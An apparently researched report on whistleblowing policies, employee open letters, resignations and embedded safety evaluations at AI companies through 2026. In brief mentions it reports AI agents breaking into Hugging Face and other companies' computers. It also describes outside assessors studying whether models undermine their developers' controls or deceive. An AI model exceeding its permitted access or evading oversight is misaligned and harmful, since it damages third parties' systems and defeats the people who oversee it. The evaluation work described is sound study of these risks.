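Meta told researchers that it was preparing an anonymous procedure for reporting AI risks. It was also enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who had published a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. At an event in London in late 2025, she made a show of sealing her lips and let her fellow speaker answer whenever the conversation approached Facebook. Her book is mainly about Facebook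 rather than AI risk, so the letter's wording might not have protected her, but Meta's AI staff can still see from her case that the company enforces such agreements.

### How far to trust the scores

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most systematic comparison of these policies. The institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, rated each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, giving 0 where it found no information. Four of the criteria closely match what the signatories wanted.

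| Points out of 10, July 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that gag clauses can't block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Allows anonymous reports with two-way contact | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protects reports to outside safety bodies and regulators | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Protects going public when other channels fail | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
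| Average for the whole policy | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

At least one of these scores looks wrong. OpenAI gets 0 for anonymous two-way contact, but its January 2026 policy plainly describes it. Full marks there would lift OpenAI's average to about 5.6, level with Google, so the order of the top three companies means very little. The Index also gives OpenAI 10 for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI could find no separate procedure for them in the same document.

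Google's scores are a bigger problem because its full policy is not public and the institute relied largely on what Google told it. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, had praised Google's openness about its whistleblower policy. That openness consisted mostly of answers to the institute's own survey. On protecting people who go public, Google scored 10 and Anthropic scored 0, though outsiders can read Anthropic's rules and not Google's.

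In the Future of Life Institute's survey (2025), Google said that its agreements limited only public disclosure and left internal reports and reports to regulators "explicitly unrestricted". Three months after the 2026 scores appeared, Andreas Kirsch published the lifetime clause from his Google DeepMind contract and complained that it made no exception for protected disclosures. Google may have written the exception into another document, but that would have been of little use to an employee who had only his contract to go by.

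Other companies' survey answers also deserve caution. The institute asked whether each company's policy protected staff who went to regulators, journalists or campaign groups when internal channels failed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all chose the most generous answer, but OpenAI added a note that its policy protected disclosures to government agencies, which is much narrower protection. xAI claimed protection only for reports to a competent regulator, which was probably more accurate.

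### The demands at five companies

The table rates what each company had done about the four demands by early November 2026. "No known change" includes companies that may already have had such a rule but have shown no sign of changing it.

| Company | No gag clauses or financial penalties | Anonymous channel | Open criticism | Going public as a last resort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Policy change, and close to binding for some former staff; mostly made before the letter | Policy change: fuller rules for an existing hotline, with no route to an independent body | Endorsement | No change outside the EU; media leaks count as misconduct |
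| Anthropic | Policy change, begun three days before the letter | Policy change: published rules, for breaches of its scaling policy only | No known change | Endorsement: a survey answer that its published policy doesn't bear out |
| Google DeepMind | Policy change in autumn 2026, only for people who leave | No known change; full policy unpublished | No known change | Endorsement: a survey answer about unpublished rules |
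| Meta | No change; it enforced a gag clause in 2026 | No change by June 2026; a new procedure in preparation | No known change | No known change |
| xAI | No known change | No known change; policy unpublished | No known change | No change; it claims protection only for reports to regulators |

No company made a binding change that fully met any of the four demands, and companies conceded less on the demands that were harder to meet. Compliance with the demand for a culture of open criticism is the hardest to assess, because policy documents don't show a company's culture. OpenAI has said that rigorous debate is essential to safe AI, but its dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 gave their colleagues a reason to doubt that statement, whatever the grounds for the dismissals.

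### What the letter added

The letter can't have caused OpenAI's main concession on contracts, which came before it. It also can't have caused Anthropic's decision to remove similar terms, if the company's own date of 1 June is right. At most, it added to the pressure on OpenAI to change its share-sale rules that June, since the signatories had asked companies not to hinder "any vested economic benefit".

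In October 2024, four months after the letter, OpenAI published its policy on how employees could raise the kind of concern the signatories had in mind. This is a better candidate for an effect of the letter, although the signatories hadn't asked for publication. In July, a whistleblower complaint to the US securities regulator had become public, and five senators then wrote to Sam Altman about OpenAI's agreements. Transformer connects the policy's publication with the row over those agreements. The letter was part of that row, but OpenAI would probably have come under pressure to publish without it.

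California's SB 53 is the most convincing explanation for the changes since late 2025. From January 2026 it required large developers to give staff an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic risks. Anthropic published its policy two weeks before the law took effect, and OpenAI revised its own 11 days after. OpenAI cites the law and directs staff to the California attorney general's hotline. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that its planned procedure would cover any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", a phrase from the statute.

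This also casts doubt on AIWI's view that Anthropic was the first company to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. The law required Anthropic to have such a channel ready within weeks, though not to publish anything, and publishing the rules then took little extra effort. Competition may also have helped, as The Information presented OpenAI's revision as an attempt to outdo Anthropic. AIWI's advice may have improved the details, though OpenAI told AIWI that the revision was under way before the advice arrived.

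The letter therefore influenced the companies mostly through other people. It gave them a short list of demands that applied to any AI company, which the exit contracts could not have supplied. AIWI quotes the demand for an anonymous channel in its case for publishing policies. Saunders attached the full text to his Senate testimony and asked for a clear point of contact and legal protection for staff who speak up. Legislators also heard the argument that whistleblower law overlooks dangers that break no law, and SB 53 covers some of those dangers. How much credit the signatories deserve for that depends on the history of the bills.

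The signatories had little direct leverage over the companies. Vox could print OpenAI's contracts and show who had signed them, but the letter contained no leaked document and accused nobody of a particular act. The signatories also didn't threaten to resign. Eight of the 13 had already left, and four of the remaining five couldn't threaten anything openly without giving up their anonymity. A company that ignored them risked some bad press and perhaps a handful of resignations. Hundreds of employees would have had to sign for a refusal to do the companies serious harm.

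## Mass letters compared, from Google in 2018 to the industry in 2026

Five letters between 2018 and 2026 attracted hundreds or thousands of signatures, while the Right to Warn letter had 13. Google gave in to one of the five and rejected two others, and OpenAI's staff used another to bring back their chief executive.

| Letter | Who signed | Demand | Threat | Cost of conceding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
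| Google, April 2018 | About 4,000, or 5% of staff | End Project Maven and never build technology for war | Resignations, a few of which happened | One small contract | Google let the contract lapse and published limits on its military work |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | About 700, or 90% of staff | Replace the board and reinstate Altman | A mass move to Microsoft | The directors' seats | Altman returned within days |
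| Google and OpenAI, February 2026 | 573 at Google (0.3%) and 93 at OpenAI (about 1%) | Refuse Pentagon terms that allow mass surveillance or autonomous weapons | None known | A fight with the Pentagon | Both companies signed agreements; OpenAI promised to renegotiate parts of its own |
| Google, April 2026 | About 600, later about 1,000 (0.3% to 0.5%) | Refuse classified military work | None known | A fight with the Pentagon | Google signed |
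| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 1,134, later 1,386 (about 4% to 5% of staff at the main companies) | US government help in building tools to slow AI development | None | Almost nothing | OpenAI and Anthropic agreed; no federal law by December |

The shares are approximate. Google's shares are percentages of all employees at its parent company, Alphabet, which had about 85,000 in 2018 and about 190,000 in 2026.

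### OpenAI's staff against its board

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. By Monday, hundreds of employees had signed a letter telling the board to resign and reinstate Altman and Greg Brockman, who had quit in protest. Otherwise, they wrote, they might join the two men at a new Microsoft subsidiary. About 700 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed. By Wednesday, OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back.

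The threat to leave OpenAI was credible because the staff had very little to lose by leaving. Microsoft had said it had jobs for all of them in a unit that Altman would run. It also supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its technology, so people could expect to continue much the same work. Once several hundred people had signed, staying was the greater risk, because those who stayed could be left with nearly worthless equity in a company of 70 employees. Investors had also been preparing to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt.

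The directors had little leverage against this threat. They had a duty to pursue a non-profit's mission, and they could hardly do so through a company that had lost nine-tenths of its staff. In the bargaining inequality, the expected loss of staff was nearly the whole company, while the directors would lose only their seats by conceding.

Microsoft and other investors also pressed for Altman's return, and Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him, changed his mind and signed the letter. The investors had no legal power to remove the non-profit's directors and could only put pressure on them. The most effective way to do that was to offer the staff jobs elsewhere, so the letter and the investors' pressure worked together. The staff didn't get everything they had asked for. One of the four directors who had dismissed Altman stayed on the board, and Altman did not immediately regain his own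 seat.

This was the most successful staff letter in the industry, but its aim was to get the signatories' chief executive and company back, not to make AI safer. Its success also removed three directors who had just tried to use the non-profit's power over the business.

Some safety researchers may have been less enthusiastic. A paper on using one AI model to explain the inner workings of another had nine authors still at OpenAI, and five of them had signed when an outsider checked the list. If each had had the same 90% chance of signing as other employees, the chance of five or fewer signing would have been less than 1%. But this is one small group, and the outsider may have picked it because the missing names stood out.

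Few safety disputes could reproduce these conditions, because they would need a rival employer ready to hire everyone and an issue on which nearly the whole staff had the same financial interest.

### Project Maven

Google's staff had much less leverage in 2018. The company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. Around 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for war. Google's leaders at first defended the contract, and several employees resigned in protest. In June the company decided not to renew the contract, and soon afterwards published a set of AI principles.

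The principles gave the staff much of what they had asked for. Google promised not to develop AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, but it didn't rule out all military work. Later that year it dropped its bid for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, citing both the principles and its lack of some necessary security certifications.

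Conceding cost Google little money. Press reports put the Maven contract at $9 million or somewhat more, less than a hundredth of a percent of Alphabet's revenue that year, although some managers had hoped it would lead to larger deals. Google also only had to let the contract expire. Staff pressure was probably the main reason for the decision, since there was no lawsuit, accident or new regulation to explain it, and the letter itself had helped generate the plentiful bad press.

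The result was only a policy change. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. He has since maintained that the principles haven't changed, and that Google still asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. But a rule against building weapons is useful because staff can point to it without having to win an argument about benefits and harms.

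### The Pentagon's terms in 2026

By early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's existing contract ruled out lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the company refused to remove those limits. The Pentagon gave it until Friday 27 February to agree, and threatened to label it a "supply chain risk", which would drive away its military customers.

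While Anthropic held out, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, they accused the government of playing the companies off against each other, so that each would give in for fear that its rivals would. They wrote that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

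WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* counts 573 signatories from Google and 93 from OpenAI, but it is not a very reliable source. It says Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, endorsed the letter, whereas the colleague who lobbied Dean at the time says he signed a court brief in support of Anthropic.

The signatories had correctly identified the problem. A company that refused the Pentagon's terms alone could expect to lose business to the others and perhaps suffer further punishment. If all of them had refused, the Pentagon would have had to offer better terms or do without the best models. But employees could only tell each other where they stood. They couldn't commit their companies, whose executives were negotiating separately.

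### OpenAI's agreement and the backlash

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline. It had publicly supported Anthropic's limits and said its contract protected them too. Some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Nolan reports that employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman later apologised for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

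The backlash probably made OpenAI reopen the contract, because the company had no other obvious reason to revisit terms it had just defended. It is harder to say how much credit staff deserve. Customers were cancelling at the same time, which cost OpenAI money directly. Anthropic was also showing that a company could refuse, which made OpenAI look worse than it would have a year earlier. The evidence supports giving staff some of the credit, but doesn't show that OpenAI would have kept the terms if only customers had complained.

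There is some evidence that OpenAI got better terms than Google. In May, Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to include some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, and that Google's didn't. He also thought Google had to change its models' safety settings if the government asked, an obligation he hadn't seen in OpenAI's text.

But OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract, and Bullock warned that other parts might undermine these assurances. The company had also claimed to have protections against surveillance when it first announced the deal, so they can't be credited entirely to the protest. Only the reopening of the contract can reasonably be attributed to pressure, and staff were one of several sources of it.

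### Alex Turner's campaign at Google

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thought another mass letter would fail. His campaign began in January 2026, after officers of the Department of Homeland Security shot and killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the department. Google had already ignored a large petition about this. He also doubted that losing 100 ordinary research engineers would matter much to the company. He reasoned that a few people who are very hard to replace drive each AI team, so he might need only ten of them, or even one, to threaten to leave.

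He was thinking of Dean, who was one of Google's first employees and co-led Gemini, the company's main AI model. In 2018 Dean had signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner concluded that Dean would have to leave if Google accepted the Pentagon's terms, and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would do a good deal to prevent that.

Turner preferred to rely on one person because a large group is easier to break up. If several senior researchers threatened to resign, Pichai could offer each a retention bonus of, say, $15 million. Once a few had accepted, the others would doubt that anyone else would resign, and they would stay too.

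Turner collected signatures from about 250 employees of Google DeepMind and Google's research division for a petition asking Dean to fight for them, to show him he had support. Several senior colleagues also signalled privately that they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai.

In March, Dean signed the court brief supporting Anthropic, which Turner had brought to his attention. Some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to depend on Google because the 2018 letter had led it to back out of Project Maven. The employees' names on the brief added to their worry that the company might back out again.

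Senior managers told Turner not to worry, because the leadership would never accept a deal that allowed all lawful uses. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought they would, citing the company's large government contracts, the antitrust pressure it faced, and an earlier case in which it had given a student protester's data to immigration officials.

He also used his holidays to write a 25-page alternative, so that Dean would have something specific to ask for. It would ban autonomous targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people, but allow uses such as missile defence. A seven-member body would review military contracts and advise the chief scientist and Pichai. Google's cloud division, which wanted the contracts, would hold two seats. The body could delay a deal by at most ten days, and if Pichai overruled it, a yearly report to AI staff would have to disclose this.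 Legal experts on military AI gave him encouraging comments.

Turner took the proposal to lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean head the review body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. On 1 April Turner wrote directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months.

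In late April, as news of a likely deal leaked, about 600 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work. Turner signed too, though he would have set a different limit. The press reported on 27 April that Google had signed the deal. Turner found out late at night from a group chat, because the company hadn't told its staff.

Under Google's agreement, its technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to follow these limits. Google's leaders told staff in an internal memo that the company "proudly" worked with the military. On the grading scale, the result is no change.

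Turner resigned over the deal. When he published his account, he knew of only one other person who had done so, a director of security for Android. Dean left in early August but hasn't publicly linked his departure to the Pentagon.

Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the deal but didn't use his influence. His evidence is that Google obtained no binding limits, and he thinks it would have obtained some if Dean had threatened to leave. But Turner also accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, which weakens this inference because Google could then only sign or walk away. Dean may have threatened to leave without changing the outcome, or may have judged that Pichai would let him go. Turner's theory that one irreplaceable person can do more than hundreds of signatories remains untested because, as far as anyone outside Google knows, Dean never made the threat.

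### Why the same method gave opposite results

The two Google letters looked similar, but the share of the workforce that signed in 2026 was only about a tenth of the 2018 share. That must have made some difference, though much of the drop was due to changes at Google.

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Project Maven, said that Google learned from the episode. It closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. It also didn't tell staff that it was negotiating with the Pentagon. A Google DeepMind researcher said in May that some colleagues still hadn't heard of the letter, or even of the deal. The 600 signatures therefore probably understate how many people objected.

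Staff also had less bargaining power. Technology workers who had once assumed they could easily find another job had been through years of layoffs and cost-cutting, and their managers now hoped to replace some of them with AI. This was less true of leading AI researchers, whom companies were still competing fiercely to hire, but they mostly didn't threaten to resign.

The biggest difference was that Google had far more to lose by conceding to its staff in 2026 than in 2018. In 2018 it gave up a contract that made up very little of its revenue, and the government did nothing to punish it. In 2026 the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for refusing its demands by ordering the military and all defence contractors to stop using the company's products within six months, and Anthropic was fighting the designation in court. Google also had far more government business than in 2018, and the same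 government was pursuing it over competition law. Meanwhile, the expected loss from disappointing staff had probably fallen.

Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had all accepted similar language, so refusing would have left it almost alone with Anthropic. Refusing wouldn't have kept AI out of classified military systems either. Similarly, when Google left Project Maven in 2018, other contractors took it over. But the 2018 letter was mostly about whether Google itself should take part in war, which it could decide alone. Turner and many of his colleagues wanted to stop the Pentagon from getting AI without limits, which would have required several companies to refuse.

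Turner thinks that if Google had signalled early that it would refuse, it might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic before the Pentagon could deal with them one by one. The argument is reasonable, but the coalition would have required chief executives to trust each other within a few weeks, and OpenAI signed on the day Anthropic's deadline ran out.

A letter with 4,000 signatures would therefore probably have failed in 2026 as well, though it might have won something smaller. The researcher who spoke to Nolan hoped only that the remaining leverage could get Google to be more open about its military contracts, a request that would have been much easier for the company to grant. Google still turns down some military work, and apparently withdrew from bidding on a drone project after an internal ethics review. That suggests staff have a better chance with a single objectionable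 contract than with a general agreement whose eventual uses nobody at Google will be able to see.

### Pacing the Frontier

The largest letter of 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July and addressed the US government, avoiding a confrontation with employers. Its signatories wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, which might speed up progress until nobody could understand or control the resulting systems. They argued that society might need more time, but that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone and the tools for a collective slowdown didn't exist. They asked the government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

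The signatories wanted the ability to pause or slow down later, but weren't asking anyone to do either yet, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

The argument about competition is a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each company gains one point by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3. Now suppose the government imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that races. Racing then yields 2 if the rival slows down and 0 if the rival races. Slowing down still yields 3 and 1, so it becomes the better choice in both cases.

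Staff can't impose such a penalty, and one company can't safely act as if it existed. Asking a government made sense, and it also meant that employers had no reason to resist.

#### Who signed

The Next Web reported 1,134 signatories at launch, in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, contains 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The list includes several people whose own protests had made news, among them Jan Leike, Neel Nanda and Daniel Ziegler. Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, who left Google DeepMind that October over its military work, are also on it.

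Almost a quarter of the people on the launch-day list, 267 in all, signed anonymously. That is a lower proportion than in the Right to Warn letter, where 6 of the 13 signatories withheld their names, but it is still surprising for a statement that senior executives had signed. Some may have disliked the publicity, and others perhaps weren't sure how long their employer's approval would last.

The list had grown to 1,324 names when Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, described it a few days later. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who was closely involved with the letter, later gave the total as 1,386, of whom 394 worked at OpenAI. She guessed that the signers made up 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier AI companies.

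Wang's range is probably too high. On the evening of the launch, Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, compared the number of signatories with the number of employees on LinkedIn. He found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed, or about 4% overall. 1,386 signatures would be a little over 5% of the same workforce. Wang's range would be right only if the companies had 14,000 to 17,000 employees in total, but LinkedIn showed more than 26,000 at three of them. She may have counted only researchers and engineers, and LinkedIn includes some people who have left or never worked there.

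#### Why companies agreed so easily

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter almost immediately. Mowshowitz quotes their statements in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Anthropic supported the petition and said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI wrote that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Both statements count only as endorsements on the grading scale.

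Altman told reporters that OpenAI had also helped to shape the language of the petition it was endorsing, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The petition was closer to a joint appeal by companies and staff than a protest against employers, and the staff's signatures showed that concern extended well beyond the executives.

The letter needed moderate wording to win so much support, because its signatories disagreed about what should happen next. Leo Gao of OpenAI wanted a coordinated slowdown because he expected AI's ability to create better AI to reach a critical point, like a runaway nuclear chain reaction. His colleague Vie McCoy signed but promised to fight a permanent pause.

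Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone, thought the letter still understated the danger. The signatories opened by observing that a dramatically better future "is not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is between 2% and 20% or above 90%, and that engineers who disagreed similarly about a bridge would close it immediately. He thought the phrase "develop security measures" was even worse because it suggested that ordinary precautions could contain machines far smarter than people.

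Mowshowitz answered that the vagueness was deliberate and correct. It let people sign if they agreed that the tools should exist, whatever they thought about the size of the risk. Soares is right that a reader could finish the letter without learning how frightened some signatories were. But a statement in Soares's words would have had far fewer names, and probably not those of the people who run the companies. The 76 signatories who published personal comments alongside the letter could be as blunt as they liked, which partly solved the problem.

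#### What followed by December

Events before the letter explain some of its reception. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, which led the Trump administration to begin acting as a gatekeeper for AI models. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Altman described that breach as the first he had felt "viscerally", and soon said in an interview that companies might have to pace development. He would quite possibly have said so without the letter.

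The letter prompted others to work out what pacing would involve. Within about a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *How to pace the US frontier*, which contained tentative proposals for American regulation. They took pacing to mean controlling when companies may develop AI above a given level of ability. They suggested that the United States might begin alone, since Chinese companies learn from American models and would have weaker ones to copy if the US slowed down.

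People still hadn't agreed on a definition of pacing four months later. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes many proposals and concludes that nobody knows exactly what pacing would look like. It counts limits on computing power or automated research as pacing, but not longer safety tests before a model's release, because those don't slow how fast AI improves inside the companies.

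When the chief executives called for a slowdown in September, they used the letter's language. Amodei went further on 30 November with an outline for legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises. Under his proposal, companies would have to assess the risks before training advanced models or using them internally, and the government could block unsafe ones. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

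That waiting period is the closest thing to what the July signatories wanted, although it would apply under American law rather than through an international effort. Amodei added that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay was a real restraint, but Anthropic chose it and could decide differently next time. Since Amodei had signed the letter himself, it is also hard to attribute the delay to pressure from his staff.

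The US government moved much less. In September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord that relied mostly on voluntary steps, such as letting internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, a former US attorney. Its job includes planning responses to threats that very advanced AI makes possible, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*. Neither measure lets the government slow AI development, and Trump opposed both pacing and binding regulation.

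In November, voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress, starting in January. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects them to have at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. They would need only four Republican senators to get an AI bill past a filibuster, a delaying tactic that takes 60 votes to overcome. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives, which Wiblin thinks would be hard without weakening the bill until it hardly mattered.

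WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reports that by early December, members of Congress were circulating several AI bills but had not agreed on what to include. Some members wanted continuous independent testing and a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their systems. Democratic Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligent AI, far more than the employees had requested.

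Public opinion had moved in the same direction. In a September poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Similar statements from more than a thousand insiders may have contributed, but so may the incidents that summer in which AI systems broke into other companies' computers.

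## The resignations and dismissals of 2026

Signing the petition Pacing the Frontier in July 2026 carried little risk because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it almost immediately. That autumn, a few employees went further than their employers would. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives, and David Robinson left OpenAI over its culture. OpenAI also dismissed three researchers who had argued for keeping its models' reasoning open to inspection.

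### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He announced his resignation in a thread on X, almost certainly on Tuesday 8 September, though news reports give different dates. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, gives Monday 7 September. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026), dated Wednesday 9 September, says he announced it "yesterday", and IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* also gives Tuesday. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) shows the posts dated 9 September, but LBC is British, and a thread posted on Tuesday evening in California would appear there as Wednesday.

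Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". At Anthropic, he said, people understood the stakes but believed that no rival would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* quotes a passage in which he says that executives who choose sensible phrasing for the press express fear in private.

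Outsiders could not check what executives say in private, but two current Anthropic employees quickly backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best, but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. He said companies kept building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

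A company can hardly describe the person it has put in charge of alignment as disgruntled or badly informed, as it can someone who has just resigned. Hubinger and Marks also showed that staff could give such warnings without leaving, though it helped that Anthropic's chief executive had been warning about AI for years. The estimate wasn't new. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked about people losing control of advanced AI.

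IBTimes Australia reported tens of millions of views for the thread. EURweb's *AI Researcher Quits Anthropic with Chilling Warning* gives more than 100 million, citing unnamed news reports. Coxon gave interviews to CNN, The Wall Street Journal and WIRED. He told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction, but that he feared systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. He told the Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

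Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but most had attracted far less attention. Most had criticised OpenAI. A public break with Anthropic was bigger news because the company presents itself as the one most concerned about safety. Coxon also spoke in a summer when AI agents had already broken into other companies' computers, so the public had some evidence of the danger.

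In his final appeal, he asked researchers inside the companies whether they would put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". He also suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable. Anthropic couldn't have imposed that alone, and he doesn't seem to have asked it for anything smaller. By the reasoning of the bargaining inequality, he could no longer threaten to leave, so he could influence the company only through its reputation and colleagues who might follow him.

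### Amodei's essay and Altman's pledge

Four days later, on Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he set out three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would do it too. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) quotes him calling "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea".

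Outside evaluators had tested AI models for years, but usually from a distance. A company might lend a laboratory a nearly finished model for a few weeks and then publish a summary of the results. The evaluators could see how the model behaved in their tests, but not what happened during training or what the engineers said to each other when a test went wrong. An evaluator who worked inside the company like an employee could find problems that nobody had thought to ask her about. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that speaking to staff is valuable because "they help you find your blind spots."

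Such evaluators would also help employees. The Right to Warn letter called for staff to be able to take concerns to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. A researcher could do this by talking to an embedded evaluator, without leaking anything or first deciding whether her worry justified a formal complaint.

### What the companies signed by December

Anthropic was the first to sign, announcing an agreement in mid-October that gave staff of the testing non-profit METR "employee-like access" to office space, hardware and internal tools. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR's staff, except in certain categories such as "model architectures", the internal designs of its models, because of the high risk of leaks. The exception is understandable, but a new architecture could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and the evaluators might then see the effect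 without knowing the cause.

On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms come from the organisations' announcements and from the extracts in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Organisation | What it will assess at OpenAI | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months | It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it formally or Apollo can establish it independently |
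| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training by trial and reward) | The first phase covers that one run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is only preliminarily agreed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour; six weeks from early December | It may not publish results on models that OpenAI has not released |

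The access OpenAI has given its outside assessors is not what Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Von Arx pointed out that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations had no established standards yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

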